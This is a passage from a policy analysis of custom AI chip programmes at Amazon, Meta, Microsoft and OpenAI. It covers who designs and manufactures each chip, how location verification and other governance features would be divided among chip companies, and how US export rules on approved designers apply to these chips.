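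One package could thus contain compute dies that Annapurna specified and Alchip laid out, along with a die from Nvidia, whose processors compete with Trainium. The closest parallel is the input-output die that MediaTek reportedly provides for Google's TPU, but that die is part of Google's programme, whereas Nvidia offers its chiplet to custom-chip designers generally. Amazon would therefore have less say over Nvidia's die than Google has over MediaTek's, and would have to ask Nvidia for any change to it that a governance feature needed.

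The plan could change before the chip reaches the market. Patel and colleagues expected the NVLink version to arrive later than the UALink one, because the extra chiplet must be integrated and tested and most of Nvidia's relevant engineers were busy with the company's next product. They also thought Amazon had secured good terms. Nvidia gains from the deal even at a lower margin, since a Trainium rack that uses NVLink still depends on Nvidia's equipment.

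The same chiplet may appear in other companies' processors. Borecraft's *Marvell wants the XPU socket and everything attached to it* reports that Nvidia invested $2 billion in Marvell in March 2026, with an agreement to make Marvell's custom chips compatible with NVLink Fusion. This is a weak source, a blog post drafted from other reporting with AI assistance. If the report is correct, Marvell's customers could also have Nvidia silicon in their packages.

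### Meta's MTIA

Meta describes its partner's role more openly than Amazon does. Meta (2026) announced in April that it and Broadcom would co-develop several generations of the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), which Meta uses mainly to rank and recommend content and to run AI models. Broadcom works on chip design, advanced packaging and networking. Meta committed to a first phase of more than one gigawatt of the chips and planned to deploy four new generations within two years.

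"Chip design" could refer to the RTL, the layout or both, and Meta doesn't separate them. The partnership uses Broadcom's XPU platform, which Meta describes as a technology for creating custom AI accelerators. The platform presumably contains circuits that Broadcom reuses across customers. If so, Broadcom wrote part of the logic in MTIA, and Meta may hold only a licence to that part. The companies have not published the details that would confirm this.

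Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, sat on Meta's board for two years. Under the April agreement he left the board and became an adviser to Meta on its custom chips, including which ones to develop. This makes it harder still to separate Meta's decisions from Broadcom's. In its announcement, Meta names no other outside firm, and no company it has acquired, as a contributor to MTIA.

Broadcom appears to deliver finished chips as well. In April 2026, TechSpot quoted it as insisting that the MTIA roadmap was "alive and well" and that the company was already shipping chips. A company that ships chips has normally ordered the wafers, so the arrangement is probably turnkey. Broadcom was rebutting analysts who doubted the programme, but in August 2026 *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) still cited Meta's and Microsoft's chips as programmes that had failed to get off the ground after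 years of work.

Reports number the MTIA generations inconsistently. TrendForce, citing supply-chain sources, expected a training chip called MTIA T1 in early 2026, supported by Broadcom and made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. IEEE ComSoc (2026) dates "MTIA v2" to early 2026, followed by a third version, Iris, with production increasing from September 2026, and a fourth in 2027. According to TechSpot, Broadcom expects the chips under the April agreement to be the first AI silicon on a 2-nanometre process, so the agreement must cover later chips than T1. I-Connect007's *Geopolitical Tensions Fuel a Wave of AI Chip Independence* also connects Broadcom with MTIA v2. All of these reports that name a design partner name Broadcom, so the inconsistent numbering matters less here than it did for the TPU.

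Meta may add a second partner later. In August 2026 TrendForce reported that some industry analysts think MediaTek could compete for Meta's chips after 2027 if it completes its next generation of SerDes circuits. Google brought in MediaTek alongside Broadcom for its own chips, but no company has confirmed that Meta will do the same.

### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft announced its first AI accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023. It told Tom's Hardware that its silicon laboratory in Redmond, Washington, had designed the chip and that TSMC was producing it (*Microsoft Reveals Custom 128-Core Arm Datacenter CPU, Massive Maia 100 GPU*). Patel and Xie (2023), in *Microsoft Infrastructure*, refer to a "backend design partner" for the same generation, so Microsoft seems to have had outside help with physical design. They also note that Microsoft had developed several generations of its own root of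 trust and installed one in every server in its data centres. Those were separate parts of the server, so they don't show who designed any root of trust inside Maia.

The second generation, Maia 200, followed in January 2026. Dighe and Levin (2026) wrote Microsoft's technical description of it, *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*. Dighe leads system architecture at Microsoft and Levin leads AI silicon engineering, so the company has senior staff for both the specification and the chip itself. According to Microsoft's *Maia 200*, the chip connects to other chips through standard Ethernet with Microsoft's own transport layer. Microsoft therefore does not depend on a proprietary link such as NVLink, though it may still have licensed the underlying SerDes circuits.

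GUC is the most likely design partner for Maia 200. Before the launch, TrendForce relayed a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times that Microsoft was developing the chip with GUC on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. I-Connect007 said GUC was responsible for both the physical design and the production of "Maia v2", presumably the same chip. That would be a turnkey contract, the kind that brings in most of GUC's sales. But both reports rely on TrendForce, so they aren't independent.

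Marvell's role is less certain. I-Connect007 reported, also before the launch, that Microsoft was working with Marvell on an enhanced version of Maia v2, partly to reduce the risk of relying on one supplier. Microsoft has since moved to Maia 300, which Borkar and Dighe presented in October 2026 in *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture*. Maia 300 might be the chip that Marvell worked on under another name, or the enhanced version might never have reached production. The timing fits either explanation, so naming Marvell as the designer of Maia 300 would be a guess.

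The evidence that Broadcom has a design role is weaker still. After the launch of Maia 200, analysts at BNP Paribas included Marvell and Broadcom among the companies that might benefit, but this doesn't establish that either helped design it. Broadcom has a clearer route into Microsoft's data centres through OpenAI's chip, which Microsoft will help to deploy. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, reported in January 2026 that Microsoft also has access to OpenAI's chip designs under their partnership and could use them if its own programme fell short. If it did, Microsoft would run a chip with OpenAI's architecture and Broadcom's layout.

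The question of who designed Maia will matter more from 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026), Microsoft said in October 2026 that it would make Maia the main hardware for running AI across its products. It plans to install enough Maia chips to draw several gigawatts of power. Shan and colleagues took their sceptical view in August, before Microsoft announced this plan, though Microsoft still has to carry it out.

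### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI is a customer for custom chips but not a hyperscaler, because it relies heavily on other companies' data centres. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would design accelerators and that Broadcom would help develop and deploy them, with a target of 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029. The two already had agreements on "co-development and supply", so Broadcom probably orders the wafers. The first chip, Jalapeño, is meant for running trained models, not training new ones. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) credited itself with the design and Broadcom with the silicon implementation, which includes physical design, while Celestica worked on boards and racks. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) also attributed the core design to OpenAI, but TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* calls the chip a joint development. Shan and colleagues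 date the tape-out to November 2025 and describe a compute die and a separate input-output chiplet, both made by TSMC, but don't specify who designed the chiplet. By August 2026, a revised version was in production at the foundry, with most volume due in late 2027. OpenAI was also well into a second generation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

### The programmes grouped by RTL, tape-out and wafer orders

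Mariana is the only chip here for which a source reports that the customer, Amazon, both designs the front end and buys from TSMC, though Alchip draws the layout. For Anita, Maia 200 and Jalapeño, the customer designs the core of the chip and a partner probably handles everything from layout to wafer orders. For MTIA, Broadcom also shares the chip design itself. Trainium2 could be like MTIA or like the other three, depending on what Marvell's "design" of it included.

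The letters and the word "missing" mean the same as in the table for Google's TPUs. "Probably" marks an inference from the evidence above.

| Chip | Who holds the RTL | Who tapes out | Who orders the wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | Probably Amazon; Marvell's share unclear (A, T) | Probably Marvell (A) | Missing |
| Trainium3, Anita | Amazon (A) | Alchip, which owns the masks (A) | Alchip (A) |
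| Trainium3, Mariana | Amazon (A) | Amazon owns the masks; Alchip does the layout (A) | Amazon (A) |
| Trainium4 | Probably Amazon; Nvidia for its chiplet in one version | Alchip leads the layout (A) | Missing |
| MTIA | Shared by Meta and Broadcom (F); division missing | Probably Broadcom (F) | Probably Broadcom (F) |
| Maia 100 | Probably Microsoft (F) | Missing; an outside partner helped with layout (A) | Missing |
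| Maia 200 | Probably Microsoft (F) | GUC (T) | Probably GUC (T) |
| Maia 300 | Probably Microsoft (F) | Missing | Missing |
| Jalapeño | OpenAI for the core design (F); input-output chiplet missing | Probably Broadcom (F) | Probably Broadcom (F) |

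## Which company can build and operate each governance feature

Amazon could probably write location-checking firmware for every Trainium3 chip on its own. Getting the keys into the chips could be harder. Amazon buys the parts for the Mariana version directly from TSMC, so it can tell the test house which keys to write to them. Alchip buys the parts for the Anita version and would normally arrange the testing, so Amazon would need Alchip's cooperation.

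Any governance feature built into a chip requires five tasks: specifying the feature, placing it in the layout, writing keys into each chip, signing the firmware, and running the service that checks the results. Nvidia does all five for its own chips or hires the companies that do. On a custom chip, two or three companies usually share these tasks under contracts that the public can't see. The table gives the likely arrangement, inferred from how companies divide the rest of the work, because they have published little about the keys in their chips.

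| Power | Usual holder on a custom chip | Who else could block or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the feature | Architecture owner | A partner or licensor that owns part of the RTL |
| Placing it in the layout | Design partner | Vendors of the circuit blocks it needs |
| Writing keys into each chip | Whoever hires the test house: the design partner under a turnkey contract, otherwise the customer | The test house; whoever signs the chips' certificates |
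| Signing the firmware | Architecture owner | Whoever sets which signing keys the chip accepts; a partner whose die runs its own firmware |
| Running the checking service | The operator, for its own purposes; nobody yet for outsiders | The operator, by blocking the messages; anyone who takes over a server |

### Specification and layout

The architecture owner normally decides whether a chip has a root of trust. It has less control when a partner supplies much of the logic, as Broadcom probably does for Meta's MTIA, because the partner may have to agree to any change in its own circuits.

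Companies can use Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips published by an industry group called the CHIPS Alliance, instead of designing their own. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as the founders, which settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. In its specification, the CHIPS Alliance asks companies to adopt the RTL and firmware unmodified. A founder that wanted a location check inside Caliptra would therefore need two of the other three to agree, or would have to depart from the common version. It could probably avoid the vote by putting the check in the chip's other firmware and using Caliptra only to attest to the chip's identity. Google and Microsoft may well use Caliptra in their own chips, but their role as founders doesn't show that any TPU or Maia contains it.

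The specification leaves layout to each company. A design partner can follow the RTL exactly and still leave the wires that carry a secret easy to probe. The architecture owner can use software to compare the finished layout with its RTL, but that comparison checks only the logic, not the layout's resistance to physical attack. The design partner therefore has some influence over how secure a feature is, even if it did not help specify that feature.

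### Keys, firmware and the checking service

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes how a test line can give a chip its identity. The tester unlocks a blank chip, checks that it works and moves it into a manufacturing state. It then writes a unique secret into the chip, and short fingerprints of the keys that the chip will accept on firmware. The chip uses the secret to generate a certificate request. A hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant box that holds signing keys, approves the request, and the tester moves the chip into its production state. The secret and the fingerprints are stored in fuses, which are memory cells that a tester can write only once. After the tester locks a group of fuses, nobody can write new values to it.

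A dishonest test house could undermine this process by keeping copies of the secrets. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, the manufacturing plan for another open-source root of trust, assumes that neither the foundry nor the test house will keep secrets safe. In one of its two methods, the chip generates its own secret and sends out only the matching public key. An HSM on the factory floor then signs the certificate with keys that belong to what OpenTitan calls the silicon creator. A hyperscaler could take that role and put its own HSM in its partner's test house. It would then control the keys even under a turnkey contract, although the partner could still refuse or delay. The plan also assumes that the foundry and the test house don't collude, which is less safe to assume when one company does both jobs.

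OpenTitan also lets a chip's later owner load its own keys after manufacture, so a hyperscaler could add a location key in its own data centre. An outside inspector should still prefer the factory certificate if another company signed it, because the hyperscaler would issue the later certificate itself.

The company that signs a chip's firmware can add a feature to chips already in use, and can also remove it in the next update. On most custom chips that company is the architecture owner, which usually operates the chips too, so a regulator that relied on firmware alone would be trusting the company it wanted to check. Dividing the signing power could help. Caliptra has separate fuses for the chip vendor's keys and the owner's keys, so two companies can each hold part of that power. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) mentions a stricter possibility, in which a chip runs only after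 several parties give cryptographic approval.

Hyperscalers already have some experience of running a checking service. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations said the company tracks the location of its in-house AI chips for security purposes. Google did not comment. If the report is right, the technical obstacles for TPUs are probably modest, at least inside Google's own data centres. Outsiders might still be unable to verify the results. Google would mostly be checking itself, unlike Nvidia, which checks its customers when it runs such a service.

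### Ping-based location verification, step by step

Suppose a cloud company owns the architecture of a chip. A design partner does the physical design and delivers finished chips under a turnkey contract, and an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) runs the testers. A regulator wants to know whether a batch of these chips is still in Singapore.

The check depends on a key that is unique to each chip. *A Comprehensive Framework for Building Highly Secure, Network-Connected Devices* (2025) describes the typical method. A random number generator produces a private key, an algorithm derives the matching public key, and a trusted authority signs a certificate for the pair. For the chip in this example, this is the only step at which all three companies have to act. The cloud company must have specified safe storage for the private key, the design partner must have included that storage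 in the layout, and the OSAT must then run the procedure on every chip, on the design partner's instructions.

A landmark server, one whose location the verifier knows, then sends the chip a challenge. The challenge is a random number, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The company that runs the service has to install and protect the server. The cloud company, as operator, has to let the message through its network to the chip.

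The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the result. The cloud company writes and signs the firmware needed to do this. The firmware should be fast, because the server can't separate the chip's signing time from the message's travel time.

The server checks the signature against the chip's certificate and converts the delay into a distance. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 km, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to that limit. If signing took 2 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 km, but relying on that tighter limit means trusting the firmware to report its own timing.

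These distances are precise enough to answer some useful questions. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds through fibre. A signed reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan. Radio signals travel faster through air, at close to 300,000 km per second, which extends the 10-millisecond bound to 1,500 km but still excludes Hainan. Using this higher speed gives officials a bound that no equipment can beat.

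In practice, indirect routes and congestion make the bound looser, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out. Tim Fist, a former engineer and director of emerging technology policy at the think tank Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the method would give a general, country-level location, far more than US export officials have now.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assign the firmware, the keys and the landmark servers to "chip manufacturers", such as Nvidia and AMD. Exporters or end users would start the checks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, asked them to. This division of tasks works for a chip with one designer. In the Singapore example, the cloud company, the design partner and the OSAT would have to share the manufacturer's tasks, and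 TSMC, which fabricates the chip, would perform almost none of them.

Different companies are responsible for the method's weak points. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. Preventing this depends on the root of trust and the layout. They propose recognising chips by their hardware characteristics instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Avellar and Grunewald add that smugglers could manipulate network routes, or take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements. They recommend a central register of where each chip should be, and many landmark servers near countries with a high risk of smuggling. A chip in a crate can't respond, so the method wouldn't detect diversion during shipping.

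Chips that work in groups can use a looser method. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes an engineer describing systems that regularly check whether their neighbours are still present. This can show that machines have stayed together, but not which country they are in. It might suit TPUs, since Google connects thousands of them into one machine. A smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection.

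### What CSET found on viability, cost and value

In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published the most thorough assessment of location verification, *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The paper concludes that the method is viable and would help enforcement, but warns that its significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

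In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Feldgoise explained to Tavenner the results of a review of methods for tracking chips. The review covered physical inspections, video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, including satellite positioning. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

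Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic than CSET about mail-in inspections, in which officials ask an owner at short notice to send in a particular chip. They rate this method as highly effective, although they acknowledge that an owner could swap serial numbers or send a replica. CSET's stricter view seems safer, because smugglers have reportedly gone to great lengths to deceive inspectors. For example, Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment that alleges a scheme to show inspectors non-working replica servers with the expected labels. On-site inspections also need care, but an inspector can at least switch a machine on.

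CSET's team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of inspections and pings. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. CSET's *Export Controls* summarises the resulting advice as a ping-based system with a few inspections. The result depends on the simulations' assumptions, but it is stronger than a single estimate because it held in every scenario. Inspections could still suit a hyperscaler's custom chips unusually well, since one visit can cover thousands of chips in one building.

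CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". Avellar and Grunewald put firmware development at under $1 million and a network of landmark servers at $2.5–12.5 million a year. An earlier study, *Location Verification for AI Chips* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a pure-software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, though it probably assumed a much smaller deployment. These estimates largely concern chips from companies such as Nvidia. For custom chips, each architecture owner would have to write its own firmware, but they could share the servers. If Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each spent $1 million on firmware, the $5 million total would still be well below the price of one advanced mask set.

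Sharing servers would require a common protocol. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the trade group TechNet asked Congress to review technical feasibility and standardisation before legislating. Both groups oppose the tracking requirements, so they benefit from delay, but their request for standards is reasonable where several companies have to make their parts work together.

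CSET expects pings to help enforcement by flagging chips outside their intended locations, which gives investigators leads, and by forcing smugglers to spend money on avoiding detection. Feldgoise said that nobody can know how much smuggling those costs would deter. By one estimate, more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise attributed part of the problem to long sales chains, in which a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller. Most custom chips go straight into their owner's data centres, which leaves fewer chances to divert them. Pings would therefore probably help less with custom chips than with Nvidia's, at least while hyperscalers keep their custom chips in their own buildings.

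CSET recommends letting each responsible company choose its own method at first, after which BIS could decide what to mandate. It also wants one party to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after a resale. That party could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET prefers that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect reports. This advice is especially relevant to custom chips because one hyperscaler may otherwise own the architecture, sign the firmware, operate the chips and assess the results.

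The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the tracking mandates in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a different account from Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that they could track chips. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine, and Foster has an interest in the bill passing. But his account is consistent with the fleet-monitoring software Nvidia already offers customers, which can verify location. Nvidia's ability to do this is still only modest evidence about custom chips, because Nvidia doesn't have to coordinate the five powers with a partner.

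### What companies can still change, and when

The later a requirement arrives in a chip's development, the fewer ways there are to meet it. The times and costs below are typical estimates for leading-edge chips. The cost of another tape-out comes from Kundojjala and colleagues, and the development time for on-chip mechanisms comes from Ansari.

| Stage | What can still change | Who has to act | Typical time and cost |
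|---|---|---|---|
| Before the RTL freeze | Anything, including a new root of trust | Architecture owner; suppliers of licensed circuits | 18 months to four years for a wholly new on-chip mechanism; much less for an existing block |
| From RTL freeze to tape-out | Small logic changes, through a formal change order | Architecture owner and design partner | Repeated verification and layout work; the delay depends on the change |
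| From tape-out to the end of testing | Keys and settings in fuses; small wiring fixes; new functions only with another tape-out | Design partner, foundry and test house | Little for keys if the circuits exist; $50–100 million and six to twelve months for another tape-out |
| After deployment | Firmware, key cancellations and minimum firmware versions | Firmware signer and operator | Under $1 million for location firmware; $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers |

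OpenAI's Jalapeño provides a rough check on the estimated time for another tape-out. A revised version was in production about nine months after the first tape-out, which is in the middle of the estimated range. OpenAI may have revised the chip for reasons unrelated to security, but a missing root of trust would have caused at least as much delay.

Because hyperscalers develop several generations at once, a new hardware requirement can come too late for more than one of them. MediaTek's second accelerator programme, which the trade press links to Google's ninth-generation TPU, is due to enter mass production in the first quarter of 2028. The chip must tape out by the end of 2027, and its RTL must freeze before that, so a hardware requirement that took effect in mid-2027 could easily be too late for it. The tenth generation would then be the first that Google could change without redoing finished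 work.

Companies can still make some changes between tape-out and the end of testing by setting fuses. In Caliptra's reference design, testers record which firmware keys the chip accepts at this stage. They also set a fuse that determines whether the chip checks that its firmware is recent enough, according to the CHIPS Alliance documentation. The design has sixteen slots for the vendor's firmware keys and sixteen more for the vendor's own secrets, so there may be room for another key even after the circuits are final. Under a turnkey contract, the design partner would have to pass the new instructions to the test house. A hyperscaler couldn't make these changes through a software update.

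Once chips are in use, the available choices depend heavily on what the testers wrote to them. Some of Caliptra's fuses can still be written, so the firmware's owner can cancel an old signing key or raise the minimum firmware version. Raising that version stops an operator from reinstalling older firmware that lacks the location check. This protection against reinstalling older firmware may be too weak on the H100.

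Anthropic alone runs its models on more than a million Trainium2 chips. If those chips already have unique keys and protected firmware, Amazon could add a location check to all of them without help from Marvell or Alchip. If they don't, Amazon could use a root of trust elsewhere in the server, similar to the one Microsoft designed and put in its own servers. That would locate the server, but someone could still remove the AI chip and take it elsewhere.

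A firmware-only requirement is therefore quick and cheap to meet on a chip that already has the right circuits and keys. Avellar and Grunewald consider it possible in about a year, whereas *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allowed two to four years. The shorter estimate is reasonable for a company that already uses signed firmware and per-chip certificates. On a custom chip, the architecture owner could meet the requirement alone, with no new work from its design partner. Firmware-only requirements are the more relevant case for current US policy because the Chip Security Act bars mandated hardware changes.

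A new hardware block involves more companies and takes longer. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, outlined one such block, a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip. The module would stop the chip from operating without valid, up-to-date firmware and, where applicable, a current licence. On a custom chip, the architecture owner would have to specify the module and connect it to the start-up process. The design partner would have to find space for it and protect it from tampering, and the test house would have to give it keys. Any of these companies could delay the product. Once a chip has such a module, though, later features are much easier to add. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding location verification to a chip with a separate guarantee processor would take less than a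 year.

Other governance features fall between these cases. Attestation needs the same keys and signatures as a location check but no landmark servers, so an architecture owner that can supply location checks can probably supply attestation too. Usage reporting also needs reliable counters. The architecture owner can specify counters for the arithmetic units, but counters for traffic between chips might sit on an input-output die designed by a partner such as MediaTek. A firmware-based limit on use is possible on existing hardware, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes it as the fastest way to deploy a hardware-backed off-switch. However, the company that signs the firmware could also turn the limit off. A limit that binds the architecture owner therefore needs circuits that the owner's firmware can't override, and the owner's design partner would have to build them in before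 tape-out.

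## How US export rules already define an approved chip designer

US export law already gives some chip designers a special status. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, a foundry can sometimes rely on a vetted designer's statement of how powerful a chip is. The rule doesn't require anyone to put governance features in a chip. But it is the main US rule in force that attaches legal consequences to being a chip's designer, although it doesn't define "designer".

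### The presumption and the three ways to overcome it

BIS runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. The most powerful AI chips fall under code 3A090.a of the EAR's control list, which covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Google gives Ironwood's peak as 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 36,912, more than seven times the threshold. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also covered if its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres is at least 5.92. BIS names tensor processing units and application-specific chips among the types covered, so custom chips are not exempt.

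A foundry may struggle to tell whether a customer's chip exceeds these limits. Its contract may forbid it from examining the design file, and the file doesn't readily show performance. In 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but it later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still qualify as 3A090.a. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and hire a packaging company to build it into something more powerful. BIS wrote that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips was "not hypothetical", and described persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

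The 2025 rule therefore reverses the burden of proof. A foundry or OSAT must presume that a logic chip is a 3A090.a chip for data centres if it was made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process. This covers most modern phone and laptop processors as well as AI chips. A company that can't overcome the presumption must follow the licensing rules for AI chips, whatever the chip is for.

The foundry or OSAT can overcome the presumption that a chip falls under 3A090.a with a datasheet or other statement from an approved or authorized designer, showing that the chip performs below the 3A090.a limits. Or, if a foundry packages the chip itself outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, it can attest that the finished package has few enough transistors. An OSAT on a BIS list of approved companies can attest to the same for chips that it packages.

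The limit for these counts is 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The published text doesn't mention 2028. To estimate the count, a company multiplies the area of each advanced logic die by the number of transistors the process can fit per square millimetre, then adds the results for all the dies in the package. If a process fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a package with one 250-square-millimetre die counts as 25 billion, which is under the limit, and a package with two counts as 50 billion, which is over it. The estimate can be much higher than the actual number, so in borderline cases a company may use the layout file to get a more exact count.

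A large chip that isn't an AI chip will fail the transistor-count test, so its maker has to rely on the designer's statement. It therefore matters a good deal which company counts as the designer of such a chip.

### Approved and authorized designers

An approved designer is a company that BIS has put on a published list. A committee of US agencies decides who joins it, based on factors such as the company's compliance with export controls, its relationships with other companies and its ability to prevent diversion. Applicants must describe their ownership and the advanced chips they expect to work on, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Companies can't apply if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. BIS can suspend or revoke a listing.

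An authorized designer doesn't need individual vetting at first. It must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of the countries that BIS considers lower-risk, most of which belong to multilateral export control agreements. It must not be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. It must also agree to report information to the foundry, which passes it on to BIS.

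Foundries report every quarter on the controlled or presumed-controlled chips they make for authorized designers. Each report identifies the designer and lists product names and quantities. It also includes a vetting form with 21 questions, such as whether the company lacks a website, is overpaying, or has given a freight forwarder as the final destination. If the foundry can't resolve the concern raised by a "yes" answer, it must investigate further before going ahead. BIS gave this job to the foundries because many companies can design such chips but only a few can make them.

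Foundries don't file these reports for approved designers, but they must still do their ordinary checks on them. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes the new checks on authorized designers as an addition to existing duties.

The approved list of January 2025 has 33 companies. It includes four hyperscalers and the three largest design partners, but neither Alchip nor GUC.

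| Company | Main role on custom AI chips | Status in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Architecture owners | Approved designers |
| OpenAI | Architecture owner | Not listed |
| Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek | Design partners | Approved designers |
| Alchip, GUC | Design partners | Not listed |
| TSMC | Foundry | Approved OSAT |
| Intel | Packaging for MediaTek's programme | Approved designer and approved OSAT |

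As Taiwanese companies, Alchip and GUC can qualify as authorized designers if they meet the other conditions. BIS may also have approved one or both by now. BIS estimated in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) that giving companies more time to apply would add 20 approved designers, but it didn't name any.

### Who attests when companies share a design

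BIS does not explain who should attest when several companies design a chip together. It added definitions of "front-end fabricator" and "OSAT" to the regulations but did not add one for "designer". In the note that sets out the presumption, it refers to "the designer" of a chip, as if each chip had only one.

Other parts of the rule give conflicting clues about who counts as the designer. In explaining who may apply for the approved lists, BIS wrote that companies can't attest to the specifications of chips they have not designed, assembled, tested or packaged themselves. An attesting designer must therefore have done some of the design, but BIS doesn't specify how much. Google could meet this test for a TPU by specifying the compute units, and Broadcom could meet it by drawing the layout.

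The reporting form suggests a different answer, because foundries must record how many chips they sold "to the integrated circuit designer". BIS apparently expected the designer to be the foundry's customer, which under a turnkey contract is the design partner. On this reading, Alchip would be the designer of the Anita version of Trainium3 and Amazon would be the designer of the Mariana version, although the two companies divide the design work the same way on both. But the form has separate entries for the authorized designer and the designer of each chip, which would be unnecessary if they were always the same company.

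Suppose Amazon specifies a video-processing chip, Alchip lays it out under a turnkey contract, and TSMC makes it on a process that fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre. The chip performs 150 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,200, well below the 3A090.a limits. But its die measures 400 square millimetres, which gives an estimated 40 billion transistors. If the actual count is also above 30 billion, neither TSMC nor an approved OSAT can overcome the presumption in 2026 by counting transistors, so TSMC needs a statement from the designer.

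The chip is the same in the following three cases, and its performance is below the limits in each, but TSMC's obligations differ. If Amazon is the designer, its datasheet is enough and TSMC has nothing to report. If Alchip is the designer, and BIS hasn't approved it since January 2025, the datasheet counts only while Alchip is authorized, and TSMC must also complete the vetting form and include the chip in its quarterly report. If Alchip's authorization lapsed, TSMC would have to treat the chip as a powerful AI processor and get a licence wherever the rules require one for such processors.

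TSMC would probably ask Amazon for the datasheet, since Amazon is on the list and knows the chip's performance. That is sensible, but BIS has not confirmed it. For OpenAI's Jalapeño the positions are reversed, because Broadcom, the design partner, is listed and OpenAI, the architecture owner, is not. A foundry that always asked the listed company would treat the architecture owner, Amazon, as the designer of one chip and the design partner, Broadcom, as the designer of the other.

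When both companies are listed, as Google and Broadcom are, a statement from either would satisfy the foundry. The ambiguity would matter only if the statement turned out to be false. Each company could then argue that the other was the designer, and BIS would have no definition to settle the dispute.

A designer's statement about performance cannot free the main custom AI chips from these controls, because they exceed the limits. Amazon puts Trainium3 at about 2,520 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of roughly 20,000. The designer's status still matters for these chips because of a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM). It lets companies send controlled chips without an individual licence to private firms outside arms-embargoed countries for development, production or storage. In the January 2025 rule, BIS limited this exception for 3A090.a chips to those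 from approved or authorized designers. TSMC might therefore have to decide who designed Trainium3 before sending unfinished chips to a packaging company in another country.

### Subsidiaries, deadlines and the changes of November 2026

The approved list also leaves it unclear whether a listing covers a company's subsidiaries. It names Alphabet but not its subsidiary Google, which designs TPUs, and Amazon but not its subsidiary Annapurna Labs. BIS almost certainly did not mean to exclude these subsidiaries.

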